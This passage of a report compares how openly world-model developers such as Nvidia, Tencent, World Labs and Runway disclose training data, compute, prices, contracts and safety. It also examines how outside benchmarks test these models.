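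The grades for AMI below are based on H-JEPA and the company's own statements. They don't cover prices because AMI has nothing on sale. The safety grade is low because H-JEPA's tests measure only how well the model plans, though this is harsh for a model that controls a simulated ant.

| Heading | Published | Partly published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sources, amount | Licences (public releases and AMI's own simulations), filtering | None |
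| Architecture and compute | Design | Parameters (layer sizes), hardware (type of chip), training compute (settings that allow an estimate) | None |
| Commercial details | None | Customers (one named partner, G42) | Revenue, product plans |
| Safety | None | None | Evaluations, safeguards, incidents |

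## Open world models from Nvidia and Tencent

The chipmaker Nvidia and the Chinese internet and games company Tencent have released the weights of world models, along with long technical reports. These releases are the strongest counterexamples to the claim that world-model developers are secretive. But both companies are much less open about their training data, and Nvidia faces lawsuits over where its videos came from.

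### What Nvidia disclosed about Cosmos

Nvidia described its first Cosmos models in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (January 2025). "Physical AI" means AI systems with sensors and moving parts, such as robots and self-driving cars. A Cosmos model predicts how a video will continue, given the video so far and a "perturbation", which can be an action or a written instruction. The basic versions take text as the perturbation. To make a model respond to a robot's commands, a developer has to train it further on recordings of that robot.

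Nvidia built two families of models. The first uses diffusion, as Genie 2 does, and its base models have 7 and 14 billion parameters. The second has base models with 4 and 12 billion parameters and works much like a language model. A tokenizer turns video into codes from a vocabulary of 64,000, and the model predicts the next code. Nvidia calls these models "Llama3-style GPT models", after Meta's language model, but trained them from scratch on video.

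Nvidia used 10,000 of its H100 chips over three months to train all the models in the report. That is at most about 22 million chip-hours, three times what Meta disclosed for Llama 4. If the chips had run without a break at 40% of their peak speed, the total would be about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the real figure is probably lower. Because the total covers several models, it can't be compared directly with legal compute thresholds that apply to each model.

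### From 20 million hours to 100 million clips

Nvidia collected about 20 million hours of video and disclosed what kinds of scene it shows.

| Category | Share |
|---|---|
| Nature dynamics | 20% |
| Hand motion and handling of objects | 16% |
| Spatial awareness and navigation | 16% |
| Driving | 11% |
| Human motion and activity | 10% |
| First-person views | 8% |
| Moving cameras | 8% |
| Computer-generated scenes | 4% |
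| Other | 7% |

Most raw video is unsuitable for training. It jumps from one scene to another, repeats itself or carries effects that someone added in editing. Nvidia's pipeline turns it into clips in five steps:

1. A program finds the cuts between shots and splits the video there. It discards shots shorter than two seconds and divides any that last more than 60 seconds.
2. Filters remove clips with no movement or a badly shaking camera, the worst 15% by picture quality, and clips with a lot of added text. They also remove animation and video game footage, because the physics in them may be wrong.
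3. A model with 13 billion parameters looks at eight frames from each clip and writes a description, which averages 97 words.
4. Another program sorts the clips into 10,000 groups by content and looks for near-duplicates within each group. It keeps the copy with the highest resolution. This step removes about 30% of the data.
5. The pipeline packs the remaining clips by resolution, shape and length, so that the training software can read them efficiently.

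This produced about 100 million clips for the main training and 10 million for fine-tuning. Even if all 100 million had lasted a full minute, they would total only 1.7 million hours. Nvidia therefore discarded roughly nine-tenths or more of the 20 million hours of footage it collected.

This account is detailed enough that an engineer at another company could build a similar pipeline from it. Google DeepMind published far less detail about the data for Genie 2 and Genie 3.

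### Where did the videos come from?

Nvidia's report describes the sources of its video footage only as proprietary datasets and "publicly available open-domain Internet videos", without naming the websites or owners. It states that 11% of the footage shows driving, but not whether that footage came from Nvidia's own test cars, a company that sells such recordings or a YouTube channel.

In August 2024, 404 Media's *Leaked Documents Show Nvidia Scraping ‘A Human Lifetime’ of Videos Per Day* used internal chats, emails and documents to describe how Nvidia collected video for Cosmos, a video model it had not yet released. According to a summary by the software developer Willison (2024), staff downloaded videos, mostly from YouTube, with a free tool called yt-dlp and kept changing the IP addresses they used. Former employees said that Nvidia had also asked them to collect video from Netflix,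 according to Digital Trends' *Nvidia reportedly caught scraping AI data from Netflix and YouTube (again)*. Some staff raised copyright concerns, and Notebookcheck reports that executives apparently gave an "umbrella approval" to go ahead.

Nvidia replied that it complied with copyright law, according to TheNote's *GeForce GPU giant has been data scraping 80 years' worth of videos*, a summary of PC Gamer's coverage. Nvidia did not say in that reply which videos it used, though a company can disclose where its videos came from and still believe that its use of them is lawful.

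It is also unclear from the leak which data Nvidia used to train the released models. The chats mention a collection of 38.5 million hours, almost twice the 20 million in the technical report. Nvidia may have dropped some of the material before training, or the two figures may count different things. Both are compatible with the rate in the leaked email, a human lifetime of video per day. Eighty years is about 700,000 hours, so at that rate Nvidia could have collected 20 million hours in a month.

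After the investigation, YouTube creator David Millette filed a class action accusing Nvidia of unjust enrichment and unfair competition, 404 Media reported. In November 2025, the owners of three more channels, including H3H3 Productions, sued in California. They cite the leaked messages and allege that Nvidia illegally bypassed YouTube's technical protections to copy millions of videos for Cosmos, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI* (2025). Like the authors' case against Meta over Books3, these lawsuits show why a company might describe its filters in detail without disclosing its sources.

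Nvidia could answer some of these questions without publishing the dataset. Its engineers built a search engine that covers all the training clips and accepts text or video queries, and they use it to find problems in the data. A creator would need a similar tool to find out whether Cosmos learned from a particular video, but only Nvidia has access to Nvidia's.

### What people can download

Nvidia released the weights of the first Cosmos models and the tokenizers under its own Open Model License, which it describes as permissive. Developers can publish modified versions, such as AIBuildAI's *Robot World Model (Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B fine-tune)*, which adapts a later and smaller Cosmos model to robot control. An AI agent trained it on its own in 29 hours on eight Nvidia chips. The fine-tuned model still falls under Nvidia's licence.

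Nvidia does not list the training clips among its releases. It did publish TokenBench, a set of 500 videos for testing tokenizers, and names the four public datasets it drew on for that set.

Nvidia went further with Cosmos 3 in June 2026. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of models that can take in and produce text, images, video, sound and actions. Nvidia released the code, five sets of weights, a benchmark, and five datasets of computer-generated scenes covering physical interactions, robots, driving, digital humans and warehouses. All of this comes under OpenMDW-1.1, a Linux Foundation licence, instead of one that Nvidia wrote.

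The Cosmos 3 report also explains how the model handles actions, which Google DeepMind left out for Genie 3. A car's steering command and a robot's joint angles have nothing in common as numbers, so Nvidia converts both into movement through space. If T is the position and orientation of a camera, hand or gripper at one moment, the action is the change since the moment before:

- action at time t = (T at time t−1)⁻¹ × (T at time t)

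For robots and human hands, the model also receives the state of the grip, such as how far a gripper is open. Each type of machine has its own small layer that translates these numbers into the model's internal format, and all types share the large network that follows. A specialist could copy this scheme for a new robot.

The five released datasets are all synthetic, which makes them the part of Cosmos 3's training data least likely to raise questions about copyright or privacy. The model also learned from real footage. A summary on Nvidia's developer page *Beyond VLAs* gives the training totals as 767 million images, 348 million videos and 8 million action samples. The page labels this summary as AI-generated, so the numbers need checking against the technical report.

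Cosmos 3 also uses a video encoder from Wan 2.2, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Nvidia keeps that encoder unchanged during training. Even a full list of Nvidia's own data would therefore omit the data used to train the encoder.

### How HY-World 2.0 builds a scene

Tencent's HY-World 2.0 is a 3D scene generator, like Marble from World Labs. Its technical report, *HY-World 2.0* (2026), claims results "comparable to the closed-source model Marble". The system builds a scene from a text or a single picture in four stages:

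1. HY-Pano 2.0 generates a panorama, a picture that covers every direction from one point.
2. WorldNav estimates the distances in the panorama, works out where a person could walk, and plans up to 35 camera paths. Some circle important objects, and others head for places that the panorama shows badly, such as the ground behind a wall.
3. WorldStereo 2.0 generates pictures along these paths. It looks up the most relevant earlier pictures as it goes, so that a house still has the same windows when the camera sees it from another side.
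4. WorldMirror 2.0 estimates the depth of each new picture. The system combines the results into a cloud of points and turns this into Gaussian splats, which Marble also produces.

Tencent describes these stages in detail, including some choices that didn't work. For example, it damaged the training data to make the model more robust, but found that too much damage made the generated views inconsistent with each other.

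It discloses much less about the data. For the panorama model, Tencent mentions a "massive collection" of real panoramas and a "large-scale set" of scenes made with Unreal Engine, a program for building video games. It gives no number for either and doesn't say where the real panoramas came from. It describes one filter, which removes pictures with visible seams or camera equipment in view. For WorldStereo 2.0, the report cites several existing collections of multi-view images, so a reader can trace part of that model's data. Tencent's account of the training gives neither the number of chips nor the amount of compute.

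### Open in stages, and perhaps not in Europe

CnTechPost's *Tencent open-sources HY-World 2.0 to turn text into playable 3D worlds* (2026) announced on 16 April that Tencent had "officially" made the model open source. The release log on the model page, Tencent's *HY-World 2.0* (2026), is more precise:

| Date | Released | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2026 | Technical report, part of the code, WorldMirror 2.0 | About 1.2 billion |
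| 11 May | HY-Pano 2.0 | About 80 billion |
| 18 May | WorldStereo 2.0 and the code for generating worlds | About 17 billion |

On the day of the headline, people could download only the part that reconstructs a scene from existing photographs or video. They could not turn text into a 3D world on their own computers until a month later. Tencent has since completed the release, and every item on its public checklist is ticked. The log lists code for running the models, but no training data or code for training them from scratch.

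Tencent wrote its own "community" licence for HY-World 2.0, and the model page sets "extra_gated_eu_disallowed" to "true". The setting's name suggests that Tencent wants to keep users in the European Union from downloading the model, which would fit its earlier licences. The licence for Hunyuan 3D 2.0, which Tencent (2025) released in January of that year, does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and neither does its licence for an image model from that September. HY-World 2.0 probably has similar limits, although the setting mentions only the EU.

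A robotics laboratory in Paris could therefore read how HY-World 2.0 works but might have no right to use it. The catalogue that reproduces the two older licences classifies them as "source-available", meaning that people can see the code but may not use it freely. "Open weights" is a safer description of HY-World 2.0 than "open source", but it still needs a note that the right to use the model may depend on the user's location.

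### Why give a world model away?

Nvidia says it released Cosmos to accelerate open research and deployment in physical AI. It also has an obvious commercial interest, because people who run or adapt Cosmos need chips, and the more companies build robots with free world models, the more chips Nvidia can sell them. It advertises the smallest model, Cosmos 3 Edge, as running on its graphics cards, DGX computers and Jetson boards for robots. This doesn't prove that Nvidia released Cosmos to sell chips, but chip sales would be a reason to release it even if Nvidia never earned anything from the model itself.

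A company may also want its format to become the standard. Robot makers that adopt Nvidia's way of describing actions will find its next model easier to use than a rival's. Tencent's HY-World 2.0 instead produces files that the common game engines can already open, so developers can try it without changing their other tools.

Tencent is also the world's largest video game company by revenue, according to The Star's *Tencent’s game studio eyes global growth with 'Honour Of Kings' spin-off* (2025). Its studios would benefit from cheaper 3D scenery, whichever company's model produced it. A free model that roughly matches Marble also makes it harder for World Labs to charge for its own. Tencent says it wants to "democratize spatial intelligence" and doesn't mention either advantage.

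Runway, a US company that sells AI video tools, released the weights of Praxis-1 in 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Praxis-1 is a model for controlling robots, which Runway calls a "world action model". It is a borderline world model because it learned from video how objects behave, but it outputs the robot's next actions rather than a picture of what will happen. The announcement mentions code for running and fine-tuning the model and describes the training data only as "large-scale video".

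Yet Runway also sells licences for its models to robotics companies, and its sales page warns that open weights "hand you a weaker model and a to-do list". It offers GWM-1, another world model for robotics, through an online service rather than as a download. Runway may be giving Praxis-1 away to attract robot makers to its paid products.

### Does the business predict openness better?

If the kind of model determined how open its developer is, models of the same kind should be about equally open. They are not.

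| Model | Kind | Weights | Developer's main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 | Video and actions | Open | Chips |
| Genie 3 | Interactive video model | Closed | Advertising, cloud services and subscriptions |
| HY-World 2.0 | 3D scene generator | Open, with probable regional limits | Games and online services |
| Marble | 3D scene generator | Closed | World models |
| V-JEPA 2 | JEPA | Open | Advertising |
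| Praxis-1 | World action model | Open | AI video tools |
| GWM-1 | Video and actions | Closed | AI video tools |

The developer's business explains somewhat better which models are open. World Labs depends on its world models for income and keeps Marble's weights private, while Nvidia, Tencent and Meta earn their money elsewhere and have released theirs. But Google has kept Genie 3 closed, although it also earns most of its money elsewhere. It rents out its own AI chips too, so the argument about Nvidia should also apply to it. Runway has one open and one closed model, so an explanation based on the whole company can't account for both.

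It works better to say, more narrowly, that companies give away the models they don't need to sell. Google sells access to Genie through a subscription, and OpenAI released gpt-oss but sells access to GPT-6 Astra. But this explanation is easy to apply after the fact, since one can say of almost any free model that its developer didn't need the money. A fair test would be to predict from a company's price list which of its next models it will give away. Seven models chosen because they are well known are not enough to settle the question.

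Neither explanation predicts what companies disclose about data. Nvidia and Tencent have good commercial reasons to release weights, but naming the owners of the videos they trained on would not increase sales of chips or games and could help people who want to sue. DeepSeek and Alibaba also released the weights of their language models without naming the sources of their training data. Meta is the exception among the large companies here, because it named the YouTube datasets used to train V-JEPA 2. Although Nvidia releases weights, it declined to answer the Foundation Model Transparency Index's questions.

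The grades below cover the first Cosmos models, as the 2025 report describes them, and HY-World 2.0.

| Heading | Cosmos (2025) | HY-World 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Partly published: hours collected, categories and filtering, but not the sources or their licences | Partly published: some existing datasets and one filter, but no amounts |
| Architecture and compute | Partly published: parameters, design, and the type and number of chips, with enough detail for a rough estimate of FLOP | Partly published: parameters and design, but not chips or FLOP |
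| Commercial details | Partly published: free to download, but no revenue or customers | Partly published: free to download and to try online, but no revenue or customers |
| Safety | Partly published: filters that block harmful inputs and outputs | Withheld: no section on evaluations, safeguards or incidents |

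## Prices, revenue and customers at World Labs and at language-model companies

Unlike Nvidia and Tencent, which earn their money from other things, World Labs set out to earn its money from world models. Fei-Fei Li co-founded the company in 2024, and it began selling Marble, its 3D scene generator, in November 2025. Because World Labs has to tell buyers what Marble costs and on what terms they may use it, its price lists and contracts contain a good deal about the product, though very little about how the company made it.

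### What a Marble world costs

Marble has a web app with four plans. The prices below are the launch prices SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. World Labs' *Subscriptions & billing* still uses the same figures for Standard and Pro.

| Plan | Monthly price | Worlds included | Price per world | What the plan adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 4 | $0 | Worlds from text, one image or a panorama |
| Standard | $20 | 12 | $1.67 | Several images, video or a 3D layout as input; editing; export |
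| Pro | $35 | 25 | $1.40 | Larger worlds, high-quality meshes, commercial rights |
| Max | $95 | 75 | $1.27 | Higher volume |

Since January 2026, developers have also been able to build Marble into their own software. World Labs' *Credits* sets the price at $1 for 1,250 credits. A standard world costs 1,500 credits, or $1.20, and a quick draft costs 12 cents. World Labs charges a small extra amount to generate a panorama if the developer doesn't supply one.

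The most capable version, Marble 1.1 Plus, can cost up to 1,500 extra credits for a large world. World Labs' system sets the number, so developers don't know the exact price in advance. World Labs has therefore published what successful requests cost up to 25 June 2026. The median was $1.28, the mean $1.71 and the maximum $2.48. At least a quarter of requests cost $2.46 or more, which suggests they were charged all 1,500 extra credits.

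OpenAI's price list for GPT-6 Astra is less helpful for predicting what a task will cost, because a customer can't tell from a price per million tokens how many tokens the task will take. The number can vary a lot between models. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of AI agents at less than a third of the estimated cost per task, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI har nettopp lansert GPT-6.2* (2026).

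A customer who wants a 3D scene could now try either a world model or a language model. TechRadar reports that an OpenAI developer had GPT-6.2 use street maps and data on more than 131,000 buildings to recreate Paris as a city people can explore in a browser. World Labs charges by the world and OpenAI by the token, so the customer would have to run both models to find out which is cheaper.

### Buying a world and inspecting the model

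Almost any adult with a payment card can buy a Marble world and examine it, for example by checking whether a room has the same proportions as the photograph it came from. The purchase doesn't give them access to the network, its weights or its training data.

The pricing guide shows that Marble turns the customer's text or picture into a panorama and then converts the panorama into a 3D world, and that World Labs bills the two steps separately. HY-World 2.0 also starts from a panorama, and Tencent published the steps that follow. For Marble's conversion step, however, the pricing guide gives only a charge of 1,500 credits.

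World Labs gave a little more detail about its next model in *Atlas* (2026), published on 1 September, which calls the model a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer". This means that Atlas uses diffusion to generate its output in sequence, taking account of everything that came before. Each image in its input has a position in 3D space, so a user can place two unrelated pictures some distance apart and have Atlas invent what lies between them. World Labs also claims that Atlas improves with more training compute. Readers would need the amounts of compute and the corresponding scores to check this, and Meta published both for RoboJEPA.

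At first only selected partners could use Atlas. Diario TI's *World Labs presenta Atlas, un modelo de IA* noted that World Labs had not announced prices, computing requirements, the partners' names or a date for general release. Ten weeks later, on 12 November, World Labs released Atlas with a set of tools and an interface for developers. Perhaps it gave no date in September simply because it was still preparing the release.

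### What customers agree to

World Labs' *Terms of Service* (2026) reveal more than its launch posts about one possible source of training data, its customers. The company may use their content to train its models. Free users can't withdraw this permission. Paying users can opt out, but World Labs doesn't have to remove their content from models it has already trained. The terms don't show that World Labs has trained on any of this material. If a user uploads photographs of a friend's flat, those may also be used for training, and the friend has no account through which to opt out.

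The terms also restrict testing. Customers may not look for security weaknesses without written authorisation, or use the service for "competitive analysis or benchmarking". The second ban appears under the heading "Competitive Restrictions", so it may not be aimed at academics, but a university researcher would have to ask permission or risk breaching the terms.

World Labs publishes its own benchmarks. In one that compared Atlas with rival video models, it gave Atlas the exact geometry of the camera's path but described the path to the other models in words, because they couldn't accept geometry. World Labs acknowledged that better instructions might have improved its rivals' results, according to Diario TI. Outsiders could try such instructions, but they would need to make sure the contract allowed it.

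A large customer has more room to negotiate, because a separately signed order form overrides the standard terms. A government agency could use such a form to require the independent testing that Amy Zegart, Li's co-author on the Stanford brief, has recommended for every government purchase.

For robotics, the most important passage is a warning that generated worlds "may not accurately represent real-world physics, dimensions, or spatial relationships". The clauses on high-risk uses are hard to reconcile. One forbids any use that could make the service a "high-risk" system under the EU's AI Act, another allows high-risk applications with "appropriate safeguards", and a third makes the customer responsible for them.

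Yet World Labs promotes its technology for training robots. In July 2026 it bought SceniX to expand its work in robotics, and a week later it published a post called "Building Worlds That Train Robots". Software companies routinely disclaim accuracy, so the disclaimer is not evidence that the worlds are inaccurate. But a robot developer needs to know how large the errors are, and the disclaimer doesn't include any measurement of them.

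World Labs limits its liability in most cases to the greater of $100 and what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A robotics company that generated 10,000 standard worlds in a year would have paid $12,000, so it could usually recover no more than that, even if a robot trained in those worlds damaged a warehouse.

### A few customers and a lot of investors

World Labs names some of its customers. Its *Announcing the World API* describes how Fenestra lets architects turn sketches into buildings that their clients can walk through. Its *Marble Labs* presents a project by Promise, which used Marble to turn archive images into 3D settings for *Harlan Coben's Final Twist*. World Labs chose these success stories for publicity, and they don't show how many customers pay, how much they spend or whether any train robots.

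World Labs had raised $1.23 billion by February 2026, according to The Indian Express's *Why AMD is buying World Labs*. Of that, $1 billion came in one round from backers including Autodesk, Nvidia and AMD. World Labs did not disclose its valuation in that round, but The Decoder's *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises one billion dollars for "spatial intelligence"* cited an earlier Bloomberg report of talks at a valuation of around $5 billion.

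Odyssey, a smaller startup that makes interactive video models, also sells developers access through an API. eWeek's *World Models Just Got Their GPT-2 Moment* quotes the company comparing this step to the arrival of GPT-2. GPT-3 would be a better comparison, because OpenAI offered it only as a service, as Odyssey does with Odyssey-2 Pro. People can try that model for free and easily judge the picture, but this doesn't help them find out what data it was trained on.

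### Why a run rate is not a year's revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their prices and some figures on use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Most of them used it for free, so the figure doesn't measure revenue. ChatGPT Pro, one of OpenAI's more expensive subscriptions, costs $200 a month, according to TechRadar.

The public has mostly had to rely on run rates for revenue, which project recent revenue over a full year. When Anthropic announced a funding round in September 2025, it said its run rate had grown from about $1 billion at the beginning of the year to more than $5 billion in August. Its actual revenue over the previous 12 months was far less than $5 billion.

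A common way to calculate a run rate is to multiply the latest month's revenue by twelve. On that basis:

1. A run rate of $1 billion in January means about $83 million in that month.
2. A run rate of $5 billion in August means about $417 million in that month.
3. If revenue grew by the same percentage every month in between, the eight months from January to August add up to about $1.7 billion.
4. The last four months of 2024 would add at most $0.3 billion, if none of them was better than January.

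The total for the twelve months to August is therefore about $2 billion, or 40% of the run rate. At August's monthly revenue, Anthropic would have needed another year to earn $5 billion. The faster a company grows, the larger the gap between its run rate and its revenue over the past twelve months. A run rate also overstates future revenue if the latest month was unusually good or if customers leave.

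Companies can also calculate run rates differently. Some might count a single large payment as if it came every month. When a cloud provider resells a model, the developer can count the whole price or only its own share. Readers can't correct for these choices unless the company explains them.

The source of the figure also matters. A company can be held accountable for a run rate it announces itself. Newspapers have also printed run rates for both companies from unnamed sources. Those may well be accurate, but the people who leak them may have an interest in the share price or the next funding round.

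None of these figures includes costs. If Anthropic had $417 million in revenue in a month, its run rate would be the same even if it spent twice that on computing.

### What a stock-market listing forces out

A company that wants to sell shares to the public usually has to publish audited accounts, which show any losses. In Hong Kong, its prospectus must also disclose how much of its revenue comes from its largest customer and from its five largest, and describe any important lawsuits. Two Chinese developers of language models, Zhipu and MiniMax, did this before listing there in January 2026.

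The requirement covers matters a company would rather not advertise. MiniMax had to disclose a copyright case that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery brought in September 2025 over its video generator, and Zhipu had to disclose US trade restrictions, imposed in January 2025, that make it harder to buy American technology. A private company can leave such problems out of its launch posts. An offering document from OpenAI or Anthropic would let readers compare the run rates with audited revenue and see how much of that revenue was spent on computing.

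A world-model company's computing costs would be just as useful to know. RTFM, an earlier interactive model from World Labs, generates video in real time on a single Nvidia H100 chip, according to Contrary Research's *World Labs*. If the chip can serve only one user at a time, each person exploring a world occupies expensive equipment for the whole session, and a $20 subscription might not cover much of that cost.

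World Labs never had to publish accounts of this kind, because it was still private when AMD bought it. AMD, a chipmaker, announced on 28 September 2026 that it would pay about $8.2 billion in shares. Its statement on completing the deal did not give a final value. As a listed company, though, AMD had to tell the US regulator how many new shares it had issued, and it reported 14,978,322, according to Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026).

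Outsiders could use that number to calculate the price. Infobae cites the financial site AI Stock Wire, which valued the shares at about $8.0 billion on 13 November, the day the deal closed. AMD did not explain the $200 million difference from the announced $8.2 billion. The difference may simply come from the number of shares having been based on AMD's average price over the previous ten trading days. An average of about $547 would produce the announced figure, while the shares were worth about $534 each at the close.

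The public knows the price of World Labs to within a few per cent but not what World Labs earned. It may never find out, because the new shares came to only about 0.9% of AMD's total, and a listed company doesn't have to report separately on a business that is small relative to the whole.

Other listed companies that develop world models are also free not to report revenue from them separately. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports revenue for large divisions such as Google Cloud, but these figures don't show Genie's revenue. Google does publish developer prices for Genie 4. A stock-market listing therefore requires much more disclosure about a company that sells only AI models, such as Zhipu, than about a world model inside a much larger business.

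### Is it secrecy or age?

World-model companies disclose less about their revenue than OpenAI and Anthropic do, but they are also younger, which may explain much of the difference. AMI Labs has no product, so it has no sales to report. World Labs had been selling Marble for only a year when AMD took over.

World Labs' age only partly excuses its not publishing total revenue. It had revenue during that year, and its detailed cost figures for Marble 1.1 Plus show that it kept track of what customers were charged, so it could have published a total. OpenAI was somewhat more open about use at the same stage. It opened GPT-3 to developers in June 2020 as its first commercial product, and within a year it had announced how many applications used the model, but not its revenue.

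Private companies tend to publish their revenue when it is impressive. Anthropic gave its revenue run rates in an announcement meant to show how fast it was growing. World Labs may have had less impressive revenue, or it may not have needed to publish the figures, since investors who put in a billion dollars can ask for the accounts privately.

World Labs' pricing gives developers more information about the likely cost of a request than OpenAI's price per token does. Overall, the commercial evidence gives little support to the idea that world-model companies are secretive by nature.

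The AMD deal is also a better test of why companies give models away. World Labs used to depend on selling access to its models, but it now belongs to a chipmaker that has the same reason as Nvidia to release them for free. AMD hopes to learn how models are changing so it can design better hardware, according to IT-Online's *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* reports that World Labs remains committed to "widely accessible open models".

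"Accessible" could just mean that anyone can pay to use the models. If World Labs releases downloadable weights for its next model, that would support the view that companies release the weights of models they don't need to sell. Atlas came out a day before the deal closed, which is too early for it to count as evidence.

### Which commercial facts matter for safety?

Investors need to know valuations and share counts, but these are of little use in judging whether a model could hurt anyone. Other commercial facts are directly relevant to safety.

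The most important thing for World Labs to disclose is where people use its model. A distorted staircase in a simulation could teach a delivery robot to misjudge a step, while in a film set it would waste someone's afternoon. World Labs' published customer stories are about films and buildings, but its research posts are about robots, so outsiders can't tell how much customers already use the model to train robots. The company could report how many customers do this, and whether those robots work near people, without naming customers or revealing its revenue.

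A company that is running out of money also has a reason to release a model before it has finished testing it, or to accept a customer it would otherwise refuse. Outsiders can look for signs of financial pressure in audited losses, computing costs and the share of revenue that comes from one or two customers. A revenue run rate is a poor guide, because losses can grow faster than revenue. The pressure on World Labs now depends mainly on what AMD expects in return for $8.2 billion.

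Contract terms also belong on the list, because a ban on benchmarking makes faults harder to discover and a low limit on liability reduces what the developer can lose from them.

The grades below are for Marble and are based on World Labs' pricing guides, terms, customer stories and announcements. The last column lists what these documents leave out.

| Heading | Published | Partly published | Absent from these documents |
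|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | None | Sources and licences (customers' content, which the terms allow World Labs to use) | Amount, filtering |
| Architecture and compute | None | Design (a panorama, then a 3D world) | Parameters, training hardware, training compute |
| Commercial details | Prices | Customers (a few names), product plans (future versions will use Atlas, without a date) | Revenue |
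| Safety | None | Safeguards (restrictions on use in the terms) | Evaluations, incidents |

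## How outsiders test world models, in benchmarks and in self-driving cars

Disclosure by developers matters less if outsiders can test the models themselves. Researchers test world models mainly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks scored the same way for every model. Self-driving cars are a harder problem because their developers use world models as simulators to test the cars. Anyone who judges the results also has to judge the simulator.

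### What two benchmarks measure

In a typical benchmark for interactive video models, researchers give each model the same starting picture and the same sequence of key presses, then score the resulting videos. Xu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldRoamBench*, did this with 12 models and 1,006 test cases lasting 10 to 60 seconds. The overall result is the average of four scores:

- Action following: software reconstructs the camera's path from the video and works out which keys match each movement. If the command was "forward" and the camera also turned right, the model gets only partial credit.
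- Visual quality: other models rate the frames, and the score drops if the worst three seconds look much worse than the best three.
- Physics: the researchers steer into walls, along raised edges and past reflective surfaces, and check whether the results are plausible.
- Memory: the camera goes somewhere and comes back, and software checks whether the place is still the same.

For the memory test, the software turns the outward and return journeys into two clouds of 3D points. Two clouds of the same room never match exactly, because each contains only a sample of points. Xu and colleagues therefore split one cloud at random and measure the average distance between its halves, which gives the level of noise. They then calculate:

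- retention = noise within the first cloud ÷ distance from the first cloud to the second, up to a maximum of 1

If the noise is 2 centimetres and the clouds are 4 centimetres apart, retention is 0.5. A second ratio, calculated in reverse, detects things the model invented, such as a door that wasn't there before. The average memory score fell from 65 in tests of up to 15 seconds to 41 in tests of more than 30 seconds. Most earlier benchmarks for these models used clips of only 5 to 10 seconds.

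*WBench* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including ordinary video generators. Its full set has 289 cases, but only models that accept text could attempt the ones with instructions, such as making it rain. All 20 models took the 158 navigation cases. Seven models appear in both *WBench* and WorldRoamBench. The table gives their scores out of 100, with first-person results for WorldRoamBench.

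| Model | Weights | Following commands, WorldRoamBench | Following commands, WBench | Physics, WorldRoamBench | Physics, WBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 (Google DeepMind) | Closed | 76.3 | 73.3 | 66.7 | 65.7 |
| Happy Oyster (Alibaba) | Closed | 88.2 | 85.1 | 61.4 | 63.5 |
| HY-World 1.5 (Tencent) | Open | 87.4 | 87.5 | 40.4 | 66.3 |
| LingBot-World (Ant Group) | Open | 90.8 | 79.8 | 31.1 | 71.2 |
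| Matrix-Game 3.0 (Skywork) | Open | 91.3 | 83.5 | 25.6 | 59.4 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 (Skywork) | Open | 89.7 | 80.6 | 12.2 | 57.1 |
| Yume 1.5 (Shanghai AI Lab) | Open | 71.8 | 72.0 | 14.3 | 65.2 |

Genie 3 is poor at following commands in both WorldRoamBench and WBench, ranking sixth of the seven models in each. The physics results differ between the two benchmarks. Genie 3 scores more than twice as high as LingBot-World on physics in WorldRoamBench, but LingBot-World ranks first of the seven in WBench.

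The difference probably comes from what each team counts as physics. Xu and colleagues deliberately cause collisions and other physical events. Ying and colleagues have an AI model judge whether movements and their causes look plausible, and combine this with a score for visible faults such as distorted shapes. A model can do well on that test if its videos are clean and little happens in them. Across the 20 models, WBench's physics scores rose with video quality (a correlation of 0.84) but not with navigation. A developer could give buyers very different impressions depending on which physics score it quoted, even if it quoted the score accurately.

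*WorldScore* (2025), an earlier benchmark, covers more kinds of model. According to its paper, it can compare 3D scene generators with video models because it turns all their output into video, which it scores for controllability, quality and dynamics. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports doubts that any single measure can cover uses as different as making a convincing clip and helping a robot complete a task.

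None of these three benchmarks can score a JEPA directly, because it outputs vectors rather than video, so V-JEPA 2's absence from the rankings isn't evidence of secrecy at Meta. *WorldFoundry* (2026) describes benchmarks that would suit a JEPA better, such as World-in-World, which measure how much a world model helps an agent plan.

### Testing Genie 3 through a web page

Researchers can download an open model, fix its settings and run the same test again a year later. Genie 3 and Happy Oyster had no downloadable weights or developer interface when Ying and colleagues tested them, so the team had an AI agent operate each model's web page. The agent uploaded a picture, waited for the world to load, held each key for five seconds and downloaded the video.

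That account comes from one appendix. According to another part of the same paper, a human operator pressed the keys for Genie 3 and the team recorded the screen. This can affect the scores because a person's timing varies, and a screen recording can blur the picture, which the benchmark rates for sharpness.

Xu and colleagues also used the public versions of the two closed models, and they acknowledge that differences in access prevented fully standardised tests. Genie 3 matched the exact command in 62% of frames, compared with 91% for LingBot-World. Some of the gap could come from delays in the web service, but outsiders can't distinguish the effects of those delays from faults in the model.

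A model may do well on a starting picture because that picture was in its training data. Xu and colleagues couldn't check this for the closed models, whose training data is secret, so they altered the pictures with an image generator to make an overlap less likely.

Xu and colleagues also found that, in first-person scenes, Genie 3 let the camera pass through walls less often when the view included a held object, such as a cup or a weapon. Telling the model in words that the viewer was human did not remove the difference. They couldn't fully explain this, but they suspect that Genie 3 partly relies on visual patterns in its data rather than an understanding of solid objects. It may have learned from games in which a player holding a weapon stops at walls, and from other footage in which a free-floating camera passes through them. A breakdown of Genie 3's training videos, like the one Nvidia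 published for Cosmos, would help researchers test this idea.

### Can a benchmark be a standard without closed models?

Xu and colleagues compare seven benchmarks for interactive world models, including their own. By their count, five include no closed models, and WBench and WorldRoamBench include two each. They don't explain the omissions.

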